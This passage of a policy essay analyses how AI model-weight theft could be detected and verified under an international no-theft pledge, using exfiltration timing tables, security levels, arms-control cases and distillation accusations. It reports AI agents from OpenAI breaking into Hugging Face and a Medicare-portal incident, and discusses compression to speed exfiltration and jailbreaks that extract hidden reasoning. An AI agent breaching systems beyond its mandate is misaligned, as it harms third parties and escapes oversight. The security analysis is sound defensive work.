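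Dwell time also starts too early for the purposes of a no-theft pledge, because it runs from the intruder's entry rather than from the copying. If an intruder spends four months finding the weights and copies them on the day he is discovered, the dwell time is 122 days, but the victim has noticed the theft within a day. If he copies them on the first day, as the BRICKSTORM hackers did with the account database, the dwell time is the same, but the victim notices the theft four months late. The published medians don't distinguish between these cases.

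### How a developer could count what it misses

The probability that a theft is ever noticed is unknown because nobody has a list of all thefts. A developer can create a known set of attempts by hiring hackers, usually called a red team, to try to copy the weights or a dummy file of the same size. It then counts how many attempts its security staff notice and records how soon. RAND recommends both automated and manual attempts of this kind, and Mandiant advises companies to measure how long their staff take to detect and respond to a red team.

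A few tests give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If staff caught 12 of 20 simulated thefts, the measured rate would be 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 36 to 81 per cent. A red team is also likely to be easier to catch than a state, because it works for weeks instead of years, obeys the law and rarely has a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. The measured rate is therefore best read as an upper limit on the chance of catching a state.

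A government could make a second estimate by comparing two lists of known thefts, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by comparing two catches. In an invented example, companies report 40 thefts and the government's spies separately learn of 30, of which 12 are also on the companies' list. The companies therefore found 40 per cent of the thefts the spies knew about. If they also found 40 per cent of all thefts, the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 58 different thefts, so neither the companies nor the spies noticed about 42.

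This works only if the two lists are independent, which is doubtful, because a careless thief is more likely to end up on both. That would inflate the overlap and make the estimated total too small. Companies would also have to report every theft they found, including the embarrassing ones.

### How well AI developers are placed to notice

RAND sorted defences into five security levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hackers, while level 5 would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that a model connected to the internet could not be defended against the most capable attackers.

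Many of the measures are meant to detect theft as much as to prevent it. At level 2, a developer logs every sensitive interaction with the weights and keeps track of copies. Level 3 adds automatic searches for unusual activity, and decoys that no honest user would touch. At level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. It also protects the logs, so that an intruder who controls the network can't simply erase them. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, which RAND thought made copying them easier to monitor or prevent. Algorithmic secrets are too small to give defenders that advantage.

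The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 was enough against anybody, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about limits on output speed, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Levels 4 and 5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work against states.

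In 2024, RAND said that frontier developers had not fully adopted even the urgent measures that were feasible within about a year, and that the hardest ones might take five years, so a developer that started at once might not have finished until 2029. Outsiders can't easily judge progress since then, partly because, as RAND accepted, companies can't responsibly publish everything about their defences. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, quoted a description of the leading laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and cited an April 2025 report in which the firm Gladstone AI judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets, including weights. Arnold was arguing for much stricter rules, and Gladstone's judgement falls well short of documenting a theft.

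Conditions in the wider technology industry give little reason to assume that detection had improved greatly by 2026. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that technology companies were the most frequent targets in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, at 17 per cent, and that attackers now exploit software flaws an average of seven days before a fix exists. Spies also favour devices such as routers that can't run ordinary monitoring software. Some copy whole virtual disks from the storage system underneath a server, which doesn't set off the server's own alarms. An AI developer could therefore miss a theft of its weights even with excellent alarms on the machines that hold them.

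### Whether victims' detection sets a ceiling

It might seem that verification of a no-theft pledge can't work better than victims' own detection of theft, because victims hold most of the evidence.

Mandiant's figures show that this is too strict, since outsiders were the first to tell the victim in about a third of all cases. If its 60–40 split applied to the illustration above, victims would discover 36 of the 60 noticed thefts themselves and learn of the other 24 from outsiders. A government that relied only on victims' alarms would learn of far fewer thefts than one that also collected warnings from security firms, police and allies.

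Warnings from outsiders tend to come later, though. A press article on Mandiant's figures, reposted on longform.social, gives a median dwell time of 25 days when outsiders reported the intrusion and nine days when victims discovered it themselves. A repost is a weak source, but a longer delay is plausible because outsiders often notice only when the intruder uses what was stolen or attacks someone else in the same way.

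An outsider's warning also has to be checked against the victim's records, and many companies delete such records after 90 days. In at least half of Mandiant's espionage cases, the intruder had been inside for 122 days or more, so a 90-day log would no longer have shown how the intruder got in. Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs for at least a year, but even a year of logs would miss the first four weeks of a 393-day intrusion. How much can be proved may depend less on the victim's alarms than on how long the victim keeps its records and whether the intruder can reach them.

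Some thefts leave nothing useful in the logs and would have to be discovered some other way. Arnold mentions an attack that reconstructs a small AI model's architecture, the structure its developers choose before training, from the power consumption of the hardware running it. An employee with permission to open the files, like the engineer accused of taking AI secrets from Google, may also look no different in the logs from a colleague doing the same work.

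The victim's government might learn of a theft from a spy in the thief's agencies or from a message intercepted from them. RAND's experts knew about state attacks that the public didn't, which is some evidence that governments see more than they publish, though the experts may have known of some because their own side carried them out. Such a source can also show who was responsible, which network records often can't. But nobody outside the intelligence services knows how often governments learn of thefts this way, so it can't be used to estimate P(ever noticed).

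A defector could be equally valuable, because someone who worked on the stolen model would know who ordered the theft. But defectors turn up unpredictably, and some exaggerate to make themselves more welcome. A thief who tells fewer people also lowers the chance that one of them will talk.

Third, a theft may be noticed because the stolen model turns up somewhere. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The Meta model appeared publicly online. A state that wanted a stolen model for hacking or research would have no reason to publish it, so this mostly exposes thieves who want customers or attention. A stolen method is even less likely to be discovered this way.

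All three routes are likely to be slow. If they revealed another 20 of the 100 thefts, but only after six months, the chance of ever noticing a theft would rise from 60 to 80 per cent, while the chance of noticing it within two weeks would stay at 30 per cent. The routes would therefore do more to make a thief fear punishment than to help a victim limit the damage.

The quickest way to find out what happened in a breach is to check the attacker's records. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. In another incident that year, involving access to a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, OpenAI learned what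 had happened only about two months later. Even a company that can search its own records may take from days to months to discover its role in a breach. A government might search a company's records if another country complained about that company, and a pledge could oblige it to do so, but it would have strong reason to refuse if its own intelligence service had taken the weights.

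## Timing calculations for a copy that cannot be recalled

Under a missile ban, detecting a violation "in time to respond" means detecting it before a hidden missile becomes a threat. Stolen model weights allow much less time, because the thief may finish copying them within hours and be able to use them within days. The thief can also duplicate them as often as it likes. No response after the copying can undo the theft, so what counts as "in time" depends on which part of the harm the response is meant to prevent.

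### From entry to a successor model

An intruder first has to get into the developer's network. If the developer expels him then, it loses nothing, but its government may not learn much, because the intruder could have been after customer records or money instead of a model.

Once inside the developer's network, an intruder has to search for the model's weights and for an account with permission to read them. This can take months, which gives the developer its best chance of stopping him. But he may find training code and research notes long before he reaches the weights, so expelling him during the search may protect the weights but not everything else.

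The developer can still prevent the loss of a complete model by cutting the connection while the weights are leaving the network. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole. That seems reasonable, although the thief may come back for the rest unless the developer closes the route he used.

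Once the copy has left, the thief has to get it running on suitable chips. The developer can no longer protect the model but can still change its own passwords and warn others about flaws that the model could exploit. The developer's government would struggle to interfere with the thief's data centre in so short a time.

First use follows installation. A response at this stage can disrupt an ongoing use, such as a public service built on the stolen model, but it can't undo a break-in the thief has already carried out with the model's help.

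Finally, the thief can use the model to train a successor. It might train its own model on the stolen model's answers, or study the weights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. From then on, the thief would keep part of the benefit even if it deleted every copy. A response could only slow the training or help the victim stay ahead.

A thief can go through these stages more than once. If he keeps his access, he can copy the next model while his government is still using the first.

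### How long the copying takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, a speed that many households can buy, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At ten megabits per second, it takes about 9.3 days.

| Speed available to the thief | One terabyte | The same model compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
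| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 93 days |

At the fastest transfer rates in the table, a thief could finish copying the model before anyone on the night shift had read the alert. At the slowest, the uncompressed model would probably be obsolete before the thief had all of it. Developers can slow a theft by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights.

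In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. Its systems can block outgoing traffic when the volume is unusual. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had otherwise taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying before being noticed. However, it designed its controls mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, so they are weak evidence that a developer could stop a state.

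*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. The draft is for developers who want to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The task force behind it hopes this will be possible by 2028 or 2029. Hardware would enforce the limit, so it would hold even if nobody noticed an attempted theft. Each developer would choose its own limit to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the size of its model and the attackers it expected. Anything too large for the limit would have to leave on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

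These limits depend on the model being much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Verification of outgoing traffic depends on this too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the size of the weights and the predictability of a model's work as the defender's main advantages, and the enormous number of customer requests as the attacker's. A limit can't be lower than what those customers need. Ten megabits per second allows about 108 gigabytes a day. If customers used half of that, a thief could take at most the other half and would need about 18.5 days to copy a terabyte.

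Extra days help only if somebody uses them to find the intruder. Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the transfer on each day it continues. The developer then has about a 62 per cent chance of noticing a 9.3-day transfer before it ends, but only about a 9 per cent chance of noticing one that takes 22 hours. This calculation slightly overstates the chance of noticing slow transfers, because they are usually less conspicuous on any given day.

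Compression could therefore undo much of a limit's effect. Developers already commonly run models at a half or a quarter of their original size, and Brown and colleagues' experiments on small models suggest that thieves could shrink weights much further, cutting the transfer time from months to days. Nobody has shown how far this would work on the largest models. The thief would also lose some of the time saved, because a heavily compressed copy needs some repair during installation before it performs well. Still, a developer that sets its limit by the full size of the file will overestimate its warning time.

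Network limits do not protect algorithmic secrets. If a training system has 50,000 lines of code averaging 40 characters each, it takes up two megabytes and could be copied out in 1.6 seconds at ten megabits per second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that people can also share secrets in conversation or glimpse them on somebody's screen. Network limits also do not stop an employee with a portable drive, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want two people present wherever staff handle the most sensitive systems.

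### Three meanings of "in time"

The time left for detection is the time until the violator benefits minus the time the response takes. In the earlier missile example, this left inspectors four months.

The strictest standard for AI would require a response before the copy is complete. The developer would then only need to cut the connection, which takes minutes and doesn't require knowing who the intruder is. With a ten-megabit limit and no compression, the developer has about nine days to notice. But this is ordinary company security, which the developer would want with or without a pledge. The pledge would be relevant only if it also forbade attempted theft. An interrupted attempt could even provide the best evidence of a violation, because the developer can watch an active intruder instead of reconstructing what he did from old records.

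A looser standard would require a response before the thief puts the copy to significant use. Suppose installation takes three days, so that use begins about 12 days after the copying starts. If the victim's government needs 60 days to identify the thief and restrict its supply of chips, it would have to detect the intrusion about 48 days before the copying starts, while the intruder is still searching.

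The loosest standard would require a response before the victim loses its lead. The thief matches the victim's current model as soon as the copy runs, but the victim regains its lead with its next model unless the thief can also improve. If the thief takes three months to train a successor with the copy's help, the more lasting loss comes after about 102 days. If the response takes 60 days, that leaves 42 days to detect the theft.

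| What the response must precede | Time until then | Time the response takes | Time left to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion of the copy | 9.3 days | Minutes | About 9 days |
| Significant use of the copy | 12 days | 60 days | None |
| Lasting loss of the victim's lead | 102 days | 60 days | 42 days |
| Threat from hidden missiles | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |

All of these figures except the transfer time are illustrative, but they would have to change a lot to make the middle standard achievable. Mandiant reports a median of 122 days to detect espionage, so even the loosest standard looks doubtful unless the intruder spent at least 80 of those days searching before copying anything.

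The standard based on significant use is the closest to the IAEA's conversion times, which assume that a state already has the plants it needs. A victim of AI theft should likewise assume that a capable state already has the chips. On that assumption, stolen weights resemble plutonium metal, which has a conversion time of seven to ten days, because they are nearly ready to use. A thief who steals a training method still has to train a model with it, so the method is more like low-enriched uranium, which a state would need months to turn into a weapon. Thefts of training methods are the hardest to interrupt, but they may leave the most time before the thief can use what it stole.

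The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails partly because inspectors could see less of an AI theft. In the IAEA's example of a route to a bomb, a state diverts spent fuel, reprocesses it at a declared plant and converts the plutonium to metal at a secret one. Inspectors who miss the diversion may still notice the reprocessing. For AI, every step after exfiltration takes place inside the thief's own data centres, which nobody inspects. Diverted plutonium is also a single object that the state can, at least in principle, be made to give back, whereas a stolen copy of a model cannot be recalled.

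So far as outsiders can tell, the leading developers can't yet count on stopping a state before the copy is complete. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* describes a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminals but not skilled state hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the newspaper that neither had fully reached even that level. Reuters could not independently verify the report. Rosen said better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow the companies' work. To gain warning time, they would give up part of the lead they wanted to protect.

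### Responses after the loss

Repairing whatever the theft exposed is the most dependable response, because the developer can do it without identifying the thief, getting the thief's cooperation, or even being sure that a theft took place. If someone steals a list of software vulnerabilities, each repair makes one entry useless, and repairing all of them would deny the thief the benefit of the theft, as Nitze's wording requires.

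A December 2026 warning about encryption shows the appeal and limits of this response. The US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were urging everyone to adopt stronger encryption at once. 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* reports the agency's warning that adversaries could steal the discoveries or make them through their own research. Stronger encryption protects future messages in both cases, but not messages that an adversary has already recorded and can decrypt later.

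Restricting the thief's computing power works best against uses that need many chips, such as serving the public or training a successor. It therefore works better against the theft of a training method than against the theft of weights for use by a small hacking team. The restriction can't remove chips the thief already owns, and if the victim's government has already cut off most sales, it has little left to withhold. In my 60-day example, I generously assumed that the restriction would stop the successor's training.

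Sanctions and public accusations do not recover stolen technology. By the time American agencies named the six Chinese firms in September 2026, the alleged distillation campaigns had already drawn on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Naming the firms could help developers look for similar activity, but it could not retrieve the answers those models had given.

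Sanctions and accusations also depend on knowing who has the copy. Brown and colleagues tested hidden marks in a model's weights that let the owner recognise a stolen copy, and found that they were effective and required few resources. The owner has to obtain the suspect weights to check for the marks, so they are most useful when a copy leaks or a defector brings one out.

The victim can also release a better model. This restores its commercial lead and makes the stolen copy less attractive to customers, but the copy is still as good at hacking as before. The new model reduces that danger only if defenders use it to find and repair flaws before the thief exploits them. Hurrying the release could mean less safety testing, and an intruder who still has access could steal the better model too.

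### Whether late detection is worth anything

The argument against relying on late detection is that a stolen model benefits the thief quickly and then loses its value. Free models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, and the median espionage case took about four months to detect. By the time a typical victim noticed, the thief would have had the model for most of the time it was ahead of free models, and anyone could download something similar. The government could no longer deny the thief any benefit. It would be considering costly sanctions over an old model, and its allies would doubt that they were worthwhile. A thief who expected this would give little weight to the risk of late discovery.

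Detecting an intruder after he has copied a model is still useful, mainly because a state rarely wants just one. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days and an intruder copies the first on the day he gets in. If he stays for 510 days, as the hackers did in the BRICKSTORM case, he can take five models. If the developer finds him after 100 days, he gets only one. Finding him then is too late to protect the first model, but it can prevent the theft of the other four and give the developer a chance to protect methods it hasn't yet invented.

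Late discovery can still lead to a penalty if the victim's government is willing to punish the theft of technology that has since become ordinary. Judging the theft by what the technology was worth when it was stolen would help.

Neither point helps much when a single use does the damage. A state that stole a way to break encryption could decrypt years of recorded messages before anyone discovered the theft, and it would not need to steal anything more.

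## Case histories of minor violations that add up

A state that takes AI technology in small pieces may never commit a theft large enough to provoke a response. James Baker wanted verification to catch patterns of marginal violations, but he did not say how to add them up. American disputes with Moscow over arms treaties show how governments responded to breaches that mattered little individually. The AI cases of 2026 raise the same problem, but it is much less certain who was responsible.

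### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only two sites each against missiles, a limit they cut to one each in 1974. The treaty barred both from defending their whole territory or laying the basis for doing so. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that it therefore restricted large early-warning radars to the edge of the country, facing outward. A radar there could warn of an attack but could not track missiles over the interior and guide interceptors to them.

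In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The site was well inside the country and the radar did not face outward. American officials raised the matter in 1983 in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides discussed complaints, and included it in their 1984 report on compliance.

The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It also proposed a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. It then accused the United States of breaking the treaty with new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit, but the United States did not drop its own complaint about Krasnoyarsk in response.

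In 1987 three members of the US Congress visited the site. They said the radar's location and direction conflicted with the treaty, and doubted it would be much use for watching space. But they largely agreed that it could not direct a missile defence. In the commission, Soviet representatives had to concede that it was poorly suited to tracking space objects.

The United States would not accept a halt in construction or a change in the radar's direction. American officials reportedly warned that they would struggle to conclude START or get it through the Senate while the radar stood. In a September 1989 letter to President Bush, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar. According to Hafemeister, the plan was to turn it into a furniture factory.

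The violation was clear, but its military significance was doubtful. Podvig and Woolf say that the Soviet Union chose the site for convenience and built the radar for early warning. Even a radar suited to guiding interceptors could have done little to defend Soviet territory from that site. Hafemeister also judges that the violation was not militarily significant. Under Nitze's definition, the Soviet Union gained practically no benefit for the United States to deny.

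The United States still had reasons to object, because a government that broke a plain rule about radars might be breaking others that mattered more. The dispute was also politically useful to Ronald Reagan, who had recently announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. This plan to defend American territory was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty, and evidence of Soviet cheating helped him answer the plan's critics. Podvig and Woolf nevertheless think that American firmness probably helped to protect the treaty and to get the INF Treaty and START ratified.

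The United States reacted much less strongly to a later Russian missile that mattered more. START prohibited both sides from adding warheads to existing types of missile. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, which was essentially its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads. This let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. The United States apparently decided not to object, and the two sides agreed that Russia would distinguish the RS-24 by marking its launcher and attaching a red-painted box to its container. How strongly a government responds to a violation can therefore have little to do with how much the violation matters.

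Krasnoyarsk was also an easier dispute than most AI thefts would be. Both sides agreed on the basic facts, and Gorbachev wanted further treaties, which gave the United States something to withhold. A standalone no-theft pledge would give the victim no comparable leverage.

### Careless breaches and undeclared missiles

The INF Treaty produced many smaller breaches. Hafemeister lists six from a report that the president sent to Congress in 1993:

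- Soviet crews moved missiles on their launchers when the treaty required them to travel separately, and notified the United States of nearly 200 such journeys.
- The Soviet Union made mistakes in the data it declared.
- It moved training launchers without giving notice.
- Two SS-12 missiles were still at a base that should no longer have had them.
- Crews briefly parked some SS-20s and their launchers outside the sites where they were to destroy them.
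- For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials refused to let inspectors x-ray missiles leaving the factory at Votkinsk.

The two governments settled these matters mostly by talking. The Soviet Union changed how it transported missiles, the parties redrew the boundaries of the destruction sites, and the Americans adjusted their x-ray procedures. Hafemeister blames sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and considers none of the six militarily significant. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers.

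The nearly 200 improper journeys were evidence of carelessness rather than the kind of pattern Baker had in mind, since a government trying to hide missiles would hardly have told the other side each time it moved one. Negotiators responded sensibly by writing more detailed rules, and START grew to 280 pages.

The 72 undeclared SS-23s that surfaced in Eastern Europe in 1990 were more troubling. The treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and the Soviet Union said it had transferred these to allies that had not signed. The United States combined several articles to argue that the Soviet Union had to destroy the missiles it owned and could not make new ones, so after signing the treaty it had none it could lawfully give away.

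In September 1991 the US arms control agency reported that the Soviet Union had run what amounted to an undisclosed programme of cooperation with these countries. The United States reaffirmed its finding that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith, and also found that it had probably violated the rules on destroying the missiles' re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

The Soviet Union destroyed 239 SS-23s, so the 72 undeclared ones made up nearly a quarter of the SS-23s then known, but less than 4 per cent of all the missiles covered by the treaty. The administration kept pressing for their destruction but told the Senate that it should not delay START because of them. It was probably right, but the undeclared missiles did more than the reported journeys to damage trust in Moscow, because they came from an arrangement that Moscow had not disclosed.

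### Six years over one cruise missile

A later dispute over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile, ended the INF Treaty. The United States said the missile could fly farther than the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. On-site inspections had ended in May 2001, so each side had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | American officials raise the missile privately with Russia |
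| 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| Late 2016 | The treaty's commission holds its first formal meeting on the matter |
| Late 2017 | The United States names the missile |
| November 2018 | It publicly explains the alleged violation |
| 2 February 2019 | It gives six months' notice of withdrawal |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

The alleged violation consisted of tests that could each look legal. Russia was allowed to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft to a long range from a fixed launcher on land, and to test a short-range missile from a mobile launcher. According to the United States, Russia tested the 9M729 to the forbidden range from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile over shorter distances from the mobile launcher on which it was deployed.

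The case therefore depended on proving that both sets of tests involved the same missile. Podvig and Woolf think the United States had convincing evidence of this. It shared the evidence with some NATO allies but never gave it to Russia or the public. Russia denied the charge throughout and made its own complaints, including that American missile-defence launchers could fire cruise missiles.

Podvig and Woolf argue that the United States made the dispute harder to settle by presenting its case gradually and secretively. The Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation before they discussed remedies, while Russia said it did not know exactly what it was accused of. But better evidence might not have saved the treaty, because Russia had long had reservations about it and the Trump administration was sceptical of arms control.

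The Krasnoyarsk and 9M729 disputes each lasted about six years after the first American complaint. A stolen AI model would be outdated by then, so a pledge could not rely on a similar process to limit the damage from a theft. The process might still help establish whether a state had stolen repeatedly.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account for roughly a year, starting in about May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips, the networks connecting them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

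The first indictment of Linwei Ding, in March 2024, alleged that he took more than 500 files. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that an expanded indictment in February 2025 raised the number to more than 1,000. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence that he took more than 2,000 pages.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a Zhisuan document proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look as if Ding was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

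In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. He found enough evidence that Ding had taken the secrets, but not enough that Ding knew or intended, when he copied them, that the Chinese government would benefit.

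The timing mattered because Ding had finished copying the files to his cloud account before he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023. In the application, he said he wanted to help China match international computing infrastructure. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) add in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof that he meant to help a foreign state. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

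On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. Chhabria thought the usual sentencing range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft.

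Ding's case would be weak evidence that China had broken a no-theft pledge. Chhabria had ruled earlier that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors failed to meet even this easier test. Proving a breach of the pledge would require showing that the state stole the files or knowingly supported the person who did, so theft by a Chinese company, or by an engineer who hopes to impress officials in Shanghai, would not be enough on its own. A government could accept less certainty than a criminal court, but it would still need some evidence of state support.

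### What the United States alleged about distillation

If distillation is theft, the thief has to take the model's abilities in small pieces. One answer is worth almost nothing to a competitor, but several million may be worth a great deal.

American companies made detailed accusations in February 2026. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had found accounts associated with DeepSeek employees who had got around its access restrictions.

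In a 23 April memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks, which are requests meant to get around a model's restrictions. Kratsios said the government had evidence, but the memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026), so outsiders could not check the accusation against any company's conduct. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that the State Department later named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable.

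In a joint advisory of 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, since at least late 2024. The agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They listed 12 American models and nine kinds of capability that DeepSeek had allegedly copied, and said Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

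The agencies also said the companies bought access through "transfer stations", intermediaries that help customers get around American providers' geographical restrictions. The companies spread requests across many accounts and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. Signs of this activity include accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

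This detail makes the accusation more credible, but it does not give outsiders evidence they can check. The entry on DeepSeek lists models and capabilities but includes no account records and does not explain how the agencies connected the requests to the company. The agencies also say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or combined two lists, but a reader cannot tell. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so copying from that model hardly seems like theft.

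These oddities do not refute the accusation, and the companies' own records may well support most of it. But China could use the oddities to dispute the advisory if the United States presented it as proof of a violation.

### Whether distillation would breach the pledge

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

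A more substantial defence is that distillation is common practice. The American agencies call it a legitimate and useful technique. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* also reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI used OpenAI's output to train its models. If a pledge treated all unauthorised distillation as theft, American companies might break it too.

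This defence is less persuasive for customers who use false identities or trick a model into revealing something its developer does not sell. The Next Web describes jailbreaks that ask a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. A developer that hides this reasoning could plausibly call it a secret. But training a rival model on ordinary answers that a customer paid for looks more like breaking a contract than theft. American law does not clearly settle the question, since courts may not treat a model's outputs as trade secrets.

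Even the worst version of the conduct might not implicate the state, because the agencies alleged only that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, not that the government supported it. If negotiators added a duty to stop known thefts, a public accusation could trigger that duty. China's government could then no longer claim that it hadn't been told, though it could still say that it had investigated and found nothing.

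The United States could respond without a pledge. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee advanced a bill in April that would create a public list of entities responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them. The bill targets the companies, so officials could use it without first establishing what the Chinese government knew.

### How to add up small thefts

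A series of thefts can be judged by its total value to the thief, which may differ from the sum of what each item is worth separately. A second copy of the same training method adds no value, and training code and the data it needs may be worth far more together than apart.

The total also depends on when officials value the stolen items. Suppose a state steals something worth $40 million every six months, and each item loses half its value every six months. At the original values, the total passes a $100 million threshold on the third theft. At current values, it approaches $80 million but never reaches the threshold. A sensible rule would therefore count each item at its value when stolen.

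Officials could avoid these valuations by counting incidents, but then they would have to decide what counts as one. The Soviet missile journeys could be counted as nearly 200 violations or as one repeated practice. Ding took more than 1,000 files, which could count as separate incidents or as one theft by one employee. Anthropic's accusation could be counted by exchanges (16 million), accounts (24,000) or companies (three).

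Large counts are a poor guide to importance. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic reported and DeepSeek for about 1 per cent, but DeepSeek might still have learned more per exchange, since Anthropic said DeepSeek concentrated on basic reasoning and alignment techniques. The counts can also include unrelated people, because transfer stations serve professors, students, software developers and resellers too, as Lawfare notes. A company that improves its searches will find more incidents even if the thieves' behavior hasn't changed.

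Evidence of central direction also helps establish whether the thefts are connected. Ten thefts by ten unrelated criminals are not a state's violation, even if their total value is enormous. Shared instructions or payments from the same office would connect the thefts, and a pattern in which each thief took exactly what the others had missed might do so too.

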